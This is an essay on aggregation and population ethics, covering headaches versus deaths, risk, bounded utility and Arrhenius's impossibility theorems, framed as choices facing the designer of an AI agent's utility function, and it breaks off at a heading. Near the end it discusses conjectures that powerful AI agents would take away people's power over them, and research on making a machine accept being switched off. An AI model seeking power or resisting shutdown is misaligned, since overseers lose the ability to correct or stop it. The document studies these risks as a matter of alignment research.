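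Broome replies by including the unfairness in the outcome. "Ben goes without after losing a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ben goes without because the agent picked Ana", and the agent can score the first higher without violating any axiom. If unfair treatment makes Ben's life worse, this fits Harsanyi's formula. If it doesn't, the agent's utility depends on something besides people's utilities, and the unanimity premise fails. In either case, Diamond's example supports adding a term for fairness, not limiting how many headaches can matter.

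### Everyday risks

We can also test the refusal against risks that people already accept, as Norcross did with day-long headaches and one-in-a-million risks of death. He thinks his argument commits most people, consequentialist or not, to accepting that enough headaches outweigh a death.

Real cases are common. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, mentions people who take painkillers before driving, although rare side effects could make them lose control of the car. He also mentions towns that plant trees beside roads because they look nice, although somebody will eventually hit one. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) gives the example of coal mining. We know that some miners will die horribly, but few of us think we must therefore give up electricity.

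The coal example is weaker than it looks, because electricity also heats homes and keeps hospitals running, which are far from trivial benefits. Lazar notes that defenders of partial aggregation sometimes make this reply to all such cases, and cites Michael Ridge's response to Norcross. The reply is much less convincing for roadside trees. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, doubts the analogy that Norcross uses to make killing for headaches seem less shocking. One difference between killing and taking everyday risks is that drivers benefit from the roads that endanger them, while the person killed to cure other people's headaches gets nothing.

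Francis gives an example without that feature. Air pollution killed around 3.3 million people worldwide in 2015, according to one estimate, and making in-flight entertainment systems contributes to it. The market for these systems is between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to spending, making them causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Francis acknowledges that this assumption is crude, but it would have to overstate the deaths more than a hundredfold for the true number to be below one. Many of the victims have presumably never been on a plane, yet it is far from obvious that we ought to stop making the systems.

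### Prospects and outcomes

A defender of partial aggregation can try to distinguish these cases from killing someone to cure headaches by asking when the agent should compare people's claims. The agent could compare each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen (the ex ante view) or the harms people will end up suffering (the ex post view). An agent that adds up utilities doesn't have to choose between them, since the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

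If the agent judges by prospects, it can hand out the headache pills, because a pill improves every person's prospects. If it judges by outcomes, it has to compare about ten deaths with ten billion headaches, so it must withhold the pills. Francis describes a more serious example, in which a vaccine would protect a hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each child a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The vaccine is in every child's interest beforehand, but about a hundred of them will die from it. Francis finds this objection to the ex post view persuasive but not decisive, since we might care more about what is actually good for those hundred children than about how their prospects looked.

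Judging by prospects, as the ex ante view does, has worse results when one person faces a large risk and many people face small ones. In one of Francis's cases, a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. The agent can save those 800 or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in ten thousand, which is too small to count against Ted's certain death, so on this view the agent should save Ted. Francis then replaces the New Yorkers with a quintillion people in Andromeda, of whom a trillion will die, and Ted now stands to lose only his left hand. The ex ante view still seems to imply that the agent should save Ted's hand.

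Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, discounts harms only for objective risk, not for risk that merely reflects our ignorance. According to Francis, Steuwer thinks that saving Ted is defensible if the lottery is truly random. But saving Ted means letting 800 people die whether or not the lottery is truly random, and it is hard to believe that the physics of the lottery machine could justify that. Johann Frick concedes that people's prospects can't be all that matters and adds a separate reason to promote welfare. Lazar replies that if this reason can outweigh people's claims, then enough headaches can again outweigh a death. Curran (2025) raises the issue for philanthropy aimed at helping future people, where the total benefits are large but each person's prospects may change very little.

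Judging by outcomes avoids these results, but it makes what the agent may do depend on how often it acts. Lazar compares a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for one person with a 90% risk of a headache for each member of a large group. The agent may prevent the headaches if the group is large enough. But if the agent decides about 100,000 such choices together, with a different person at risk of death in each, one death is expected. Nobody's claim to avoid a headache is relevant against a death, so the agent must prevent the death and let all the headaches happen. Lazar points out that governments would then have to stop treating minor ailments if the money could save even one life.

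Another of Francis's objections to the ex post view involves three lotteries with 100 million tickets. A ticket holder whose number comes up dies. In each case, the agent can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger.

- Ted holds 99 million tickets.
- Ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each.
- Only Bill has a ticket, and he has just one.

The chance that someone dies is 99% in the first two lotteries, so the ex post view treats them alike, and the agent must stop both. But the agent may ignore Bill's risk when he is the only person with a ticket, since we would drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though the drive imposes a similar risk on pedestrians. So the fingers count against Bill's claim when it is the only one, but not when other people have equally small claims. That conflicts with the reason for limiting aggregation,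 which was to compare claims one person at a time.

### Mixed views

Lazar and Francis both combine prospects with outcomes. In Francis's view, the worst harm a person might suffer determines whether we can dismiss their claim as irrelevant. Their expected loss determines whether the claim can make other claims irrelevant and how much it adds to the total. A small risk of death therefore always counts, even when someone else faces certain death, but it doesn't make broken fingers irrelevant.

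| Choice | Judging by prospects | Judging by outcomes | Francis's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand out the headache pills or withhold them | Hand out | Withhold | Hand out |
| Save Ted or 800 randomly chosen New Yorkers | Ted | The 800 | The 800 |
| Prevent Ted's 99% risk of death or 99 million broken fingers | Ted's risk | Ted's risk | Ted's risk |
| Prevent the same risk, spread over 99 million people, or the broken fingers | The fingers | The risk | The fingers |
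| Save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers die | The Texans | The Texans, on common versions | The New Yorkers |

Lazar compares each person's expected loss with others' total expected harm, leaving out harms too small to be relevant. A person has no claim if they would have a duty to bear their own risk to prevent that harm. If nobody has a claim, the agent minimises expected harm. Suppose 10,000 people each have a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, and a vast number of others each have a 90% risk of a headache. Anyone would have a duty to accept a headache to prevent one expected death, and would plausibly have a duty to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death to prevent millions of headaches. Nobody has a claim, so the agent can prevent the headaches.

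So on both views headaches can outweigh an expected death if enough people share the risk. They keep the refusal only as a special protection for people who individually face a high risk. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, also rejects a single method for all cases, and would judge by prospects when people's claims don't conflict.

This protection is hard to write into a utility function. The lotteries with Ted and with 99 million entrants give the same outcomes the same probabilities, except for who dies. An agent that maximises expected utility and doesn't care who dies must treat them alike. Diamond's coin toss has the same structure, and in both cases the designer can either drop independence or make the agent's score depend on how much risk each victim faced beforehand.

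### Horton's corridor

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that there can be no adequate form of partial aggregation. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out the argument with slightly simplified cases, using "a zillion" for some enormous number:

1. You can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-a-zillion chance that this will kill someone else. It seems that you should snap.
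2. You can cure a zillion headaches by snapping your fingers, but one random person out of a zillion others will die. Partial aggregationists think you should not snap.
3. You walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each one cures a headache and gives somebody a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and its holder dies.

Each button offers the same trade as the first case, so you should press it. But pressing all of them has the same result as snapping in the second case, which partial aggregation forbids.

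Francis avoids the contradiction by allowing the snap in the second case, since the risk to each person is tiny. Horton finds it bizarre to give absolute priority over headaches to a known person but not to a random victim. Francis answers that our intuitions about the two cases do differ. If in-flight entertainment systems killed a few known people with a rare allergy each year, it would seem much more plausible that we ought to stop making them.

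Wu replies that the conflict also arises when the agent knows what each choice will do, so risk isn't the real problem. Suppose partial aggregation requires the choices in the middle column.

| Day | The agent saves | The agent doesn't save |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

By Wednesday evening, the agent has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, but it could have saved twice as many of each. Wu concludes that partial aggregationists must accept that a series of choices can be unacceptable even if each choice is acceptable by itself.

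Wu thinks there are independent reasons to deny this. Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, and a dollar isn't enough to tip the balance. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday you may choose coffee over tea plus a dollar. You would then have had one of each, but you would be two dollars poorer than if you had chosen the other drink on both days. This shows that the principle fails for some permissible choices. It does less to justify the losses in the table, because an agent that knew about all three choices on Monday could easily have avoided those losses.

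A designer can't use Wu's reply to defend a utility function that forbids the snap in the second case. Suppose the buttons are pressed one at a time. If pressing them all has a lower expected utility than pressing none, then at least one press must lower expected utility. The agent would have to refuse to cure that person's headache at a one-in-a-zillion risk, although it accepted the same trade for someone else. Parfit's million choices led to the same conclusion.

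### Lexical priority

Lazar shows that giving headaches no weight whenever they compete with a life does not preserve the refusal if the agent maximises expected value. Suppose Xavier has a 99% risk of dying unless the agent treats him, and there is a 10% chance that a billion other people will get headaches, which the agent could prevent instead. Saving Xavier's life is worth 1,000,000. Preventing a headache is worth 1 if Xavier is healthy, and nothing if he is dying. Treating him therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Preventing the headaches has value only if Xavier is healthy and the others are ill, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. With a billion headaches at stake, the expected value is 1,000,000, so the agent prevents the headaches instead of treating Xavier.

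Headaches never outweigh a life within a single outcome here, but they do when values are averaged across outcomes. Lazar mentions lexical decision rules and bounded values as possible remedies but doesn't work them out.

A lexical agent gives up continuity. It first minimises the expected number of deaths and considers headaches only to break ties. It treats Xavier, as we wanted, but it would also treat him if his risk were one in 10³⁰ and everyone else on Earth were certain to get a headache. It withholds the pill from all ten billion people although they all want it, so it also violates Harsanyi's unanimity premise. Real options almost never tie on expected deaths, so its choice between two pharmacies might depend on the fifteenth decimal place of its traffic-risk estimates.

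The designer could tell the agent to ignore any risk of death below, say, two in a billion. If the limit applies to each pill separately, the agent hands out all ten billion and accepts about ten deaths, which is what lexical priority was supposed to prevent. If it applies to the total risk, the agent can give out two pills at most. A limit also replaces one sharp break with another, because a risk just above it outweighs any number of headaches while one just below it is ignored.

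### Bounded utility

A bounded function keeps continuity and still satisfies the refusal when outcomes are certain. Let each death cost 1, and let curing N headaches be worth

$$0.5 \cdot \frac{N}{N + 400{,}000{,}000}.$$

No number of headache cures is worth more than half a life. In Lazar's example, the headaches are now worth at most a thousandth of half a life, so the agent treats Xavier. Curing one headache slightly outweighs a one-in-a-billion risk of death, so the agent will also give somebody the pill.

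But it won't give the pill to everybody. Each pill adds the same risk, but the agent values each cure less than the one before. After about 47 million pills, it values another cure at less than one-billionth of a life, so it stops. The nearly ten billion people left have the same headache, face the same risk and want the pill just as much. Giving them all a pill would improve everyone's prospects. The agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem it had to violate unanimity.

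The problem is more serious if the cap applies to deaths too. Suppose the badness of D deaths is D/(D + 1,000,000). The badness of one billion deaths is then about 0.9990, and that of ten billion is about 0.9999. The agent would rather accept a 99.9% chance that ten billion people die than the certainty that one billion do, because the additional nine billion deaths add almost nothing to the badness.

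The designer can cap headaches and leave deaths uncapped, as in the pill example. The agent then keeps responding to each additional death, but it will also gamble on tiny probabilities of saving enormous numbers of people. It would let nine people die for a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10²¹ others, because the expected number saved is ten.

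## Applying the choice when the number of people varies

Many policies change how many people will exist, as well as how well off they are. Finding a formula that works for a fixed population doesn't settle how an agent should rank the results of such policies. For example, a priority-weighted sum with α = 2 gives each person a score of −1/W. It ranks outcomes for a fixed group of people sensibly enough, but every score is negative, so each new person lowers the total, even one at welfare 100. If we add 1 to every score, the rankings of equal-sized populations stay the same, but any new person above welfare 1 now raises the total. The designer has to choose that constant, and the headache case can't be used to choose it because the number of people in it never varies.

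The Nash product has a similar fault. Adding a person with welfare W multiplies the product by W, so it counts as an improvement only if W is above 1, and which level of welfare equals 1 depends on the unit of measurement.

### Total, average and critical-level welfare

For $n$ people with average welfare $\bar W$, the main candidates are:

- total welfare, $n\bar W$;
- average welfare, $\bar W$;
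- critical-level welfare, $n(\bar W - c)$.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes the critical level $c$ as the welfare above which adding a person is an improvement. The three formulas always agree when the number of people, $n$, is fixed. When $n$ varies, we also have to define zero welfare. We take a life above zero to be worth living and a life below zero to be worse than no life for the person who has it.

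The table compares ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 with two hundred trillion people at 0.01, and sets the critical level at 10. The population at 0.01 has the greater total welfare once it contains more than a hundred trillion people.

| | Ten billion people at 100 | Two hundred trillion people at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 0.01 |
| Critical-level | 900 billion | about −2,000 trillion |

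The first row shows what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. This is the same conflict as in the headache case, with whole lives in place of small benefits. Each life at 0.01 adds as much to the total as keeping someone at 100 instead of 99.99, and enough such lives outweigh ten billion excellent ones.

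Someone can accept that enough headaches outweigh a death and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking outcomes by average welfare allows this, because it aggregates fully when the population is fixed, but no number of people at a welfare level of 0.01 can bring the average up to 100.

The critical-level formula avoids the conclusion by counting each life at 0.01 as −9.99. But the conflict returns just above the critical level, since ninety trillion people at 10.01 score as much as the ten billion at 100. A defender can reply that a life at 10.01 is a decent one, and raise the level further if it isn't. However, *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard* (2025) warns that a high critical level has drawbacks as well as benefits. Every life between zero and the critical level counts as a loss.

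In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gives an example in which the level is 10. Adding ten people at 5 lowers the score by 50, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 20. An agent that must do one or the other should therefore create the person with negative welfare. Arrhenius calls the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare a Sadistic Conclusion.

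The result gets worse with larger numbers. Ten billion people at −100 score −1.1 trillion, and so do 220 billion people at 5. A population of more than 220 billion at 5 therefore counts as worse than ten billion people in agony. Economists call this the Very Sadistic Conclusion. According to *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022), the critical-level formula implies the Repugnant Conclusion if the level is zero and the Very Sadistic Conclusion if it is positive.

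Average welfare has sadistic implications too. Suppose ten billion people are at 100. One new person at −100 would be 200 below the average, while five new people at 50 would be 250 below it in total. Adding the five lowers the average more, so adding the person at −100 counts as better. And if everyone alive is at −100, adding people at −90 counts as an improvement.

### Arrhenius's theorem

These failures have a common source. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out four conditions from a book by Arrhenius that no utility function can meet together:

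- **Quality:** at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality Aversion:** take any three welfare levels and any group at the highest. If we add enough people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
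- **Dominance Addition:** raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

To see the conflict, let A be a population that satisfies Quality, with $n$ people at welfare 100. Suppose that 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 all count as very low positive welfare.

1. Raise the $n$ people from 100 to 101 and add $m$ people at 0.01. This step compares A with a population in which the same people are better off and others also have lives worth living. By Dominance Addition, the new population is at least as good as A.
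2. Put all $n + m$ people at 0.02. This step compares a huge loss for the few with a tiny gain for the many. By Inequality Aversion, the equal population is at least as good as the unequal one if $m$ is large enough, so choose such an $m$ at the start.
3. Raise everyone from 0.02 to 0.03. This step compares two equal populations of the same size. By Egalitarian Dominance, the change is an improvement.
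4. By transitivity, the population at 0.03 is better than A. But its members all have very low positive welfare, so by Quality A is at least as good. This is a contradiction.

The second step involves adding up small benefits. If we rank the two populations by total welfare, 10,098 people have to gain 0.01 to offset each person's fall from 101 to 0.02. Priority weights would lower that number, and under maximin it is one. A partial aggregationist may say that no number is enough, and so reject Inequality Aversion.

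Total welfare violates Quality. Average welfare violates Dominance Addition because the added people, at 0.01, lower the average. The critical-level formula also violates Dominance Addition because it counts those people as losses.

*Utilitarianism on the front lines* mentions a rank-discounted formula that avoids both the Repugnant and the Very Sadistic Conclusions. Like the geometric Gini, it gives the worst-off person the largest weight and each better-off person a smaller one. Suppose the critical level is zero, the first weight is 1, and each later weight is 1% smaller than the one before. The weights then never add up to more than 100, so a population at 0.01 scores at most 1, however large it is, while ten billion people at 100 score 10,000. But this formula also violates Dominance Addition. If a thousand people at 0.01 join the ten billion, they get the thousand largest weights, and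 the score drops from 10,000 to about 1.4.

Dominance Addition looks like the easiest condition to give up. Parfit told Arrhenius that he had doubts about a similar principle when the added people are much worse off than everyone else. Arrhenius's 1999 theorem therefore replaces it with two conditions. Non-Sadism rules out Sadistic Conclusions. Minimal Non-Extreme Priority says that, for some number $q$, raising one person from slightly negative to very low positive welfare can't make up for $q$ people falling from very high to very low positive welfare. Anyone who thinks enough large losses can outweigh one person's small gain accepts this. His version of Quality compares groups that we might add to an existing population, and his Inequality Aversion is weaker than the one above.

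Start with $p + q$ people at 100 and one person at −1.

1. Moving the one person and the $q$ people to 0.03 is no improvement, by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.
2. Replacing the other $p$ people with any number at 0.03 is no improvement either, by the version of Quality, if we chose $p$ suitably. Use $p + r - 1$ people, so that $p + q + r$ people are now at 0.03.
3. Lowering everyone to 0.02 makes things worse, by Egalitarian Dominance. The starting population is therefore better than $p + q + r$ people at 0.02.
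4. But if $r$ is large enough, those people at 0.02 are at least as good as $p + q$ people at 100 and $r$ people at 0.01, by Inequality Aversion.
5. By Non-Sadism, adding the $r$ people at 0.01 was at least as good as adding the one person at −1. So the people at 0.02 are at least as good as the starting population, which contradicts step 3.

This proof works even if the ranking leaves some populations unranked. It also doesn't require us to measure how much better one life is than another, as long as we can put some lives in order.

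### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The philosopher Michael Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) lists his reasons for distrusting the intuition against it. We have a poor grasp of very large numbers, and we are bad at seeing that many small values can add up to a large one. We may also imagine ourselves as members of the two populations being compared and prefer the one where we would be happier. And when we try to imagine a life barely worth living, we may picture one that is actually bad.

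The last point seems the most serious, because it doesn't depend on the size of the population. Someone who pictures a life of drudgery and pain is right that more such lives wouldn't make the world better, but they have imagined a life with welfare below zero.

People who can accept the Repugnant Conclusion may find the Very Repugnant Conclusion much harder, which is that the total also favours a population with ten billion people at −100 and more than two hundred trillion at 0.01 over a population of ten billion people at 100. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, shows that a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding this conclusion is enough for another impossibility theorem.

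Huemer's opponents also face difficulties. Zuber and colleagues mention an argument that even average welfare has repugnant implications when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a quadrillion people with neutral lives already exist. Adding ten billion people with welfare of 100 raises the average from 0 to 0.001, while adding a quadrillion people with welfare of 0.01 raises it to 0.005. Judged by the average, it is better to add the quadrillion people whose lives are barely worth living.

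In a joint statement, 29 philosophers and economists, including Broome, Fleurbaey and Torbjörn Tännsjö, agree that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that its other properties also matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why avoiding it shouldn't be a requirement. Some think the theorems are good arguments for the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is defined well enough for us to judge the conclusion, or point out that no real choice may ever involve such a large population. These reasons support quite different utility functions. The statement removes one reason for rejecting total welfare without giving a designer a reason to adopt it.

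The signatories also note that Parfit later called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake", because we can't reject strong arguments just by saying that their conclusions are implausible.

### What people judge

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. In one, respondents compared a civilization of 1,000 people at 100 on a happiness scale from −100 to +100 with a larger but less happy one. The researchers told some to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. In the table, 1 means the small civilization is definitely better, 4 means the two are equally good, and 7 means the large one is definitely better.

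| Large civilization | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| A million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| A billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People clearly care about more than the total, because the billion people at 50 have 500,000 times as much total welfare as the 1,000 at 100. Caviola and colleagues infer that most people would reject the Repugnant Conclusion. They are probably right, although they never asked about lives barely above zero. But the answers hardly changed when the large civilization grew from 100,000 to a billion, as we would expect if Huemer is right about large numbers. Individual answers also varied widely, so an average near 4 doesn't mean that most people were indifferent.

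Of the 622 recruits, 96 misunderstood the scale and thought that a person at zero would be extremely unhappy. Caviola and colleagues excluded them, but report the same pattern of results with everyone included. Still, since so many people misread a labelled scale, we should be wary of assuming that participants understood "barely worth living" as intended.

In another experiment, respondents compared a world of 1,000 people at −100 with a world containing the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, they preferred the second world, which has nearly twice as much suffering but a better average. Yet when asked in general terms, they said it is bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if those people are less unhappy than the current average. About 35% of respondents gave opposite answers to the specific and general questions. A formula fitted to the answers about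 the two worlds would lead an agent to create miserable people to improve the average, which many of the same respondents would oppose.

### Giving some lives lexical priority

We could also give each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as deep relationships and great achievements, and one for everything else. The agent compares populations by their total higher goods, and uses the second total only to break ties. No number of lives barely worth living can then outweigh the ten billion excellent lives, if only the excellent lives contain higher goods.

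This ranking violates Inequality Aversion, because under it a small gain in something else for the many never justifies the few losing all their higher goods. A defender can reply that the condition seemed plausible only because we assumed that small gains always add up to a large one. The defender is refusing to add up small gains, as in the headache case, and the spectrum argument applies unless there is a real gap between lives with higher goods and lives without. Higher goods also take priority when the rest of life is good, so one person with a single higher good and nothing else would outrank ten billion people who lacked only that good.

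### Leaving a range of lives neutral

Many philosophers think that we should improve people's lives but have no reason to create more happy people. The critical-level formula doesn't capture this, because adding a person makes no difference only if their welfare is exactly at the critical level. Suppose instead that adding a person with welfare anywhere between 0 and 10 leaves the world equally good. Then a world where Ana exists at 5 and a world where she exists at 9 are each as good as a world without her, and so as good as each other. But the world where she is at 9 is surely better.

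John Broome's theory avoids this by making the neutral level vague. One way to apply the idea is to let one population count as better only if it scores higher on every critical level from 0 to 10. The two hundred trillion people at 0.01 then aren't better than the ten billion at 100, since they lose if the level is 10. But they aren't worse either, since they win if it is 0. Arrhenius's ten people at 5 and one person at −10 also become unranked as additions. So the agent no longer has to call either conclusion true, but it can't deny them. (Eckersley reads the theorem itself as evidence of this kind of uncertainty.)

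There is some evidence that people don't regard new lives as neutral. When Caviola and colleagues described a world of a million people with neutral lives, respondents thought that adding one person at 100 would make it better, and that adding one at −100 would make it worse by about as much. They also report a study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of respondents thought that the child's possible happiness and suffering both mattered to the decision, while 15% thought that only the suffering did. These results count against the view that happy lives are always neutral. They don't test whether lives from 0 to 10 are neutral, because a life at 100, which is full of bliss, is far above that range.

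With a neutral range, adding people can also keep a real loss from counting as a change for the worse. Suppose everyone in the population of ten billion falls from 100 to 99, and another ten billion people come into existence at 9. The score rises by 80 billion if the critical level is 0 and falls by 20 billion if it is 10. The two outcomes are therefore unranked, although everyone in the original population is worse off and the new lives were supposed to make no difference.

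## Acting when no single utility function fits the intuitions

An agent that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked can't have a utility function. Eckersley thinks that agents with power over people's lives should leave some pairs unranked rather than maximise a total ordering, meaning a complete and transitive ranking. His 2019 paper is subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), but he also applies the argument to narrower systems, such as software that allocates doctors' time or scores that help courts decide whom to imprison.

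### Five responses to the theorems

Eckersley starts from Arrhenius's theorems about populations and weighs five responses. He argues that these conflicts matter even if present systems make only small changes, because medical software already trades some patients' length of life against other patients' quality of life and fertility, and because human supervisors can approve a chain of small decisions with bad results overall, as in Parfit's million choices. He also claims that the theorems apply to the QALYs that the NHS uses. That claim is less convincing because Arrhenius's conditions compare populations of different sizes, and most treatments don't change how many people will exist. The spectrum argument is more relevant to a hospital because it doesn't require anyone new to be born.

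An objective learned from people's choices will still violate one of the principles if it is a total ordering. The choices will also conflict with each other. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that someone who has to choose between options they can't rank may choose differently on different days. They prove that a machine that learns from these choices will then model the person as less than fully rational.

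Combining the competing formulas doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent scores outcomes by total welfare plus ten billion times average welfare. With ten billion people, the two parts count equally, but with ten trillion, the total makes up 99.9% of the score. The mixture also ranks a population with welfare 0.01 per person above ten billion people at 100 once the first population reaches about two hundred trillion. Total welfare alone requires a hundred trillion, so including the average only doubles the number.

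Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the unwelcome principles into a system while people disagree so much about which to accept. But a designer who waits for agreement still has to make the system do something, and its behaviour may follow one of the disputed principles anyway.

Eckersley prefers to build uncertainty into the objective. The agent can use an incomplete ordering, or it can assign probabilities to different complete orderings. He proves that each approach requires a minimum amount of uncertainty.

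### How much uncertainty the theorems require

The proof in the last section compared four populations, A, B, C and D. Dominance Addition makes B at least as good as A, Inequality Aversion makes C at least as good as B, and Egalitarian Dominance makes D better than C. But Quality makes A at least as good as D, so the rankings form a cycle.

Suppose the agent tries to leave A and D unranked by leaving only Quality undecided. The other three conditions and transitivity still imply that D is better than A. The same happens with any other single condition, because the remaining three form a chain between the two populations it compares. The agent must therefore leave at least two conditions undecided.

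Leaving two conditions undecided, Inequality Aversion and Quality, is enough here. B is then at least as good as A, and D is better than C, but no comparison links the two pairs.

Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", but the name overstates what the agent achieves, because Quality requires A to be at least as good as D, and an agent that leaves them unranked doesn't accept that. Arrhenius's 1999 proof also works for incomplete rankings, so its conditions still conflict if we take them literally. The benefit is that the agent never has to assert the opposite of a principle it finds compelling.

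Suppose three principles form a circle: B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. The agent gives equal probability to three orderings.

| Ordering, best first | The principle it breaks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | A is better than C | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | B is better than A | 1/3 |
| B, A, C | C is better than B | 1/3 |

Each principle then has a one-in-three chance of being violated. The agent can lower one of these chances only by raising another, because every complete and transitive ordering violates at least one principle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. With $n$ principles in the circle, at least one must have a probability of violation of $1/n$ or more. Eckersley derives the same bound with a longer argument, from the limits that transitivity places on the probabilities for each pair.

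The bound is weak when the circle is long. The series from torture to dust specks has 1,375 steps, and the judgment that the specks are less bad than the torture completes the circle. An agent can therefore be more than 99.9% confident in each of these 1,376 judgments, even though they can't all be true.

The agent still needs a rule for choosing an option based on these probabilities. In the table, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, each with a probability of two thirds. An agent that always switches to the option more likely to be better will therefore keep cycling through the three. Eckersley suggests choosing the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. In this example the agent would always ask, because each option has a one-in-three chance of being best. He also suggests choosing at random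 among the options that are likely enough to be best. Such an agent will sometimes violate each principle, but it won't systematically violate the same one.

### Two unproved conjectures about power

Eckersley also thinks uncertain objectives would make powerful AI systems safer. People may interfere with almost any goal an agent has, so the agent has some reason to take away their power. He conjectures that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain will nearly always try to do this. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless other people probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

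He proves neither of them, and his theorems don't support them, because the theorems concern which rankings are consistent, not how agents pursue their goals. The exception in the conjecture about uncertain agents could also cover most cases that matter. Someone who can switch an agent off threatens nearly everything it might want to achieve. An agent that can't decide between total and average welfare might still find that controlling more resources helps it increase both.

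The closest formal result comes from Benavoli and colleagues, who model a machine that can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the person isn't fully rational, the machine will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants, though this uncertainty alone isn't sufficient. It is also uncertainty about one person's wishes rather than about how to rank populations. Benavoli and colleagues use lexical priority to make the machine obey a shutdown instruction, so that no amount of success at its task can justify ignoring the instruction.

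### Choosing between unranked options

Eckersley calls the choice between unranked options the largest difficulty for his proposal. The agent could do nothing, ask a person, look for a clearly better option, choose at random, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie. Doing nothing makes sense only if it is harmless. For example, if saving a life and relieving a vast number of headaches are unranked, doing neither is worse than doing either one.

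To ask for help, the agent must first notice that the options are unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed as optimisers can't do this. When an agent prefers neither of two options, the usual test is to improve one slightly. If the options were equal, the agent should now prefer the improved one, so if it still prefers neither, they were unranked. An agent that adds up weighted objectives always finds one option better or the two equal, so this test never identifies its options as unranked.

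Other systems list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives at once, and they have the opposite fault of listing too many. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so such a system lists both, although nobody would find the choice hard.

Asking people is also too slow for some decisions, since a self-driving car has to pick a path at every time step. One solution is to ask them about the rule beforehand. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers and recorded each policy's deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances. They discarded policies that did worse than another in every respect and let policymakers choose among the rest. The chosen policy then ranks the candidates for each organ automatically. But this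 ranking is a complete ordering, so the approach settles the hard choice in advance.

If nobody can help, the agent can choose any option that isn't worse than another available one. This works for a single choice but can go wrong in a series. For example, the last section's agent prefers one population to another only if it scores higher at every critical level from 0 to 10. Suppose it is planning for ten billion people at welfare 100. It can switch to a plan with those people at 99 and another ten billion at 9, which it ranks neither above nor below the first plan. Later, after it has spent the money but before any of the additional people exist, it can cancel the expansion.

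| Plan | Score if the critical level is 0 | Score if the critical level is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep: ten billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 900 billion |
| Expand: ten billion at 99 and ten billion at 9 | 1,080 billion | 880 billion |
| Cancel: ten billion at 99 | 990 billion | 890 billion |

Keep and Expand are unranked, so the agent may switch from Keep to Expand. Expand and Cancel are unranked too, so it may then switch to Cancel. It ends up with ten billion people at 99 when it could have had them at 100, and nobody has gained anything. Treating unranked plans as equal doesn't help, because Keep and Cancel would then both be equal to Expand, and so to each other.

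### Ways out of the trap

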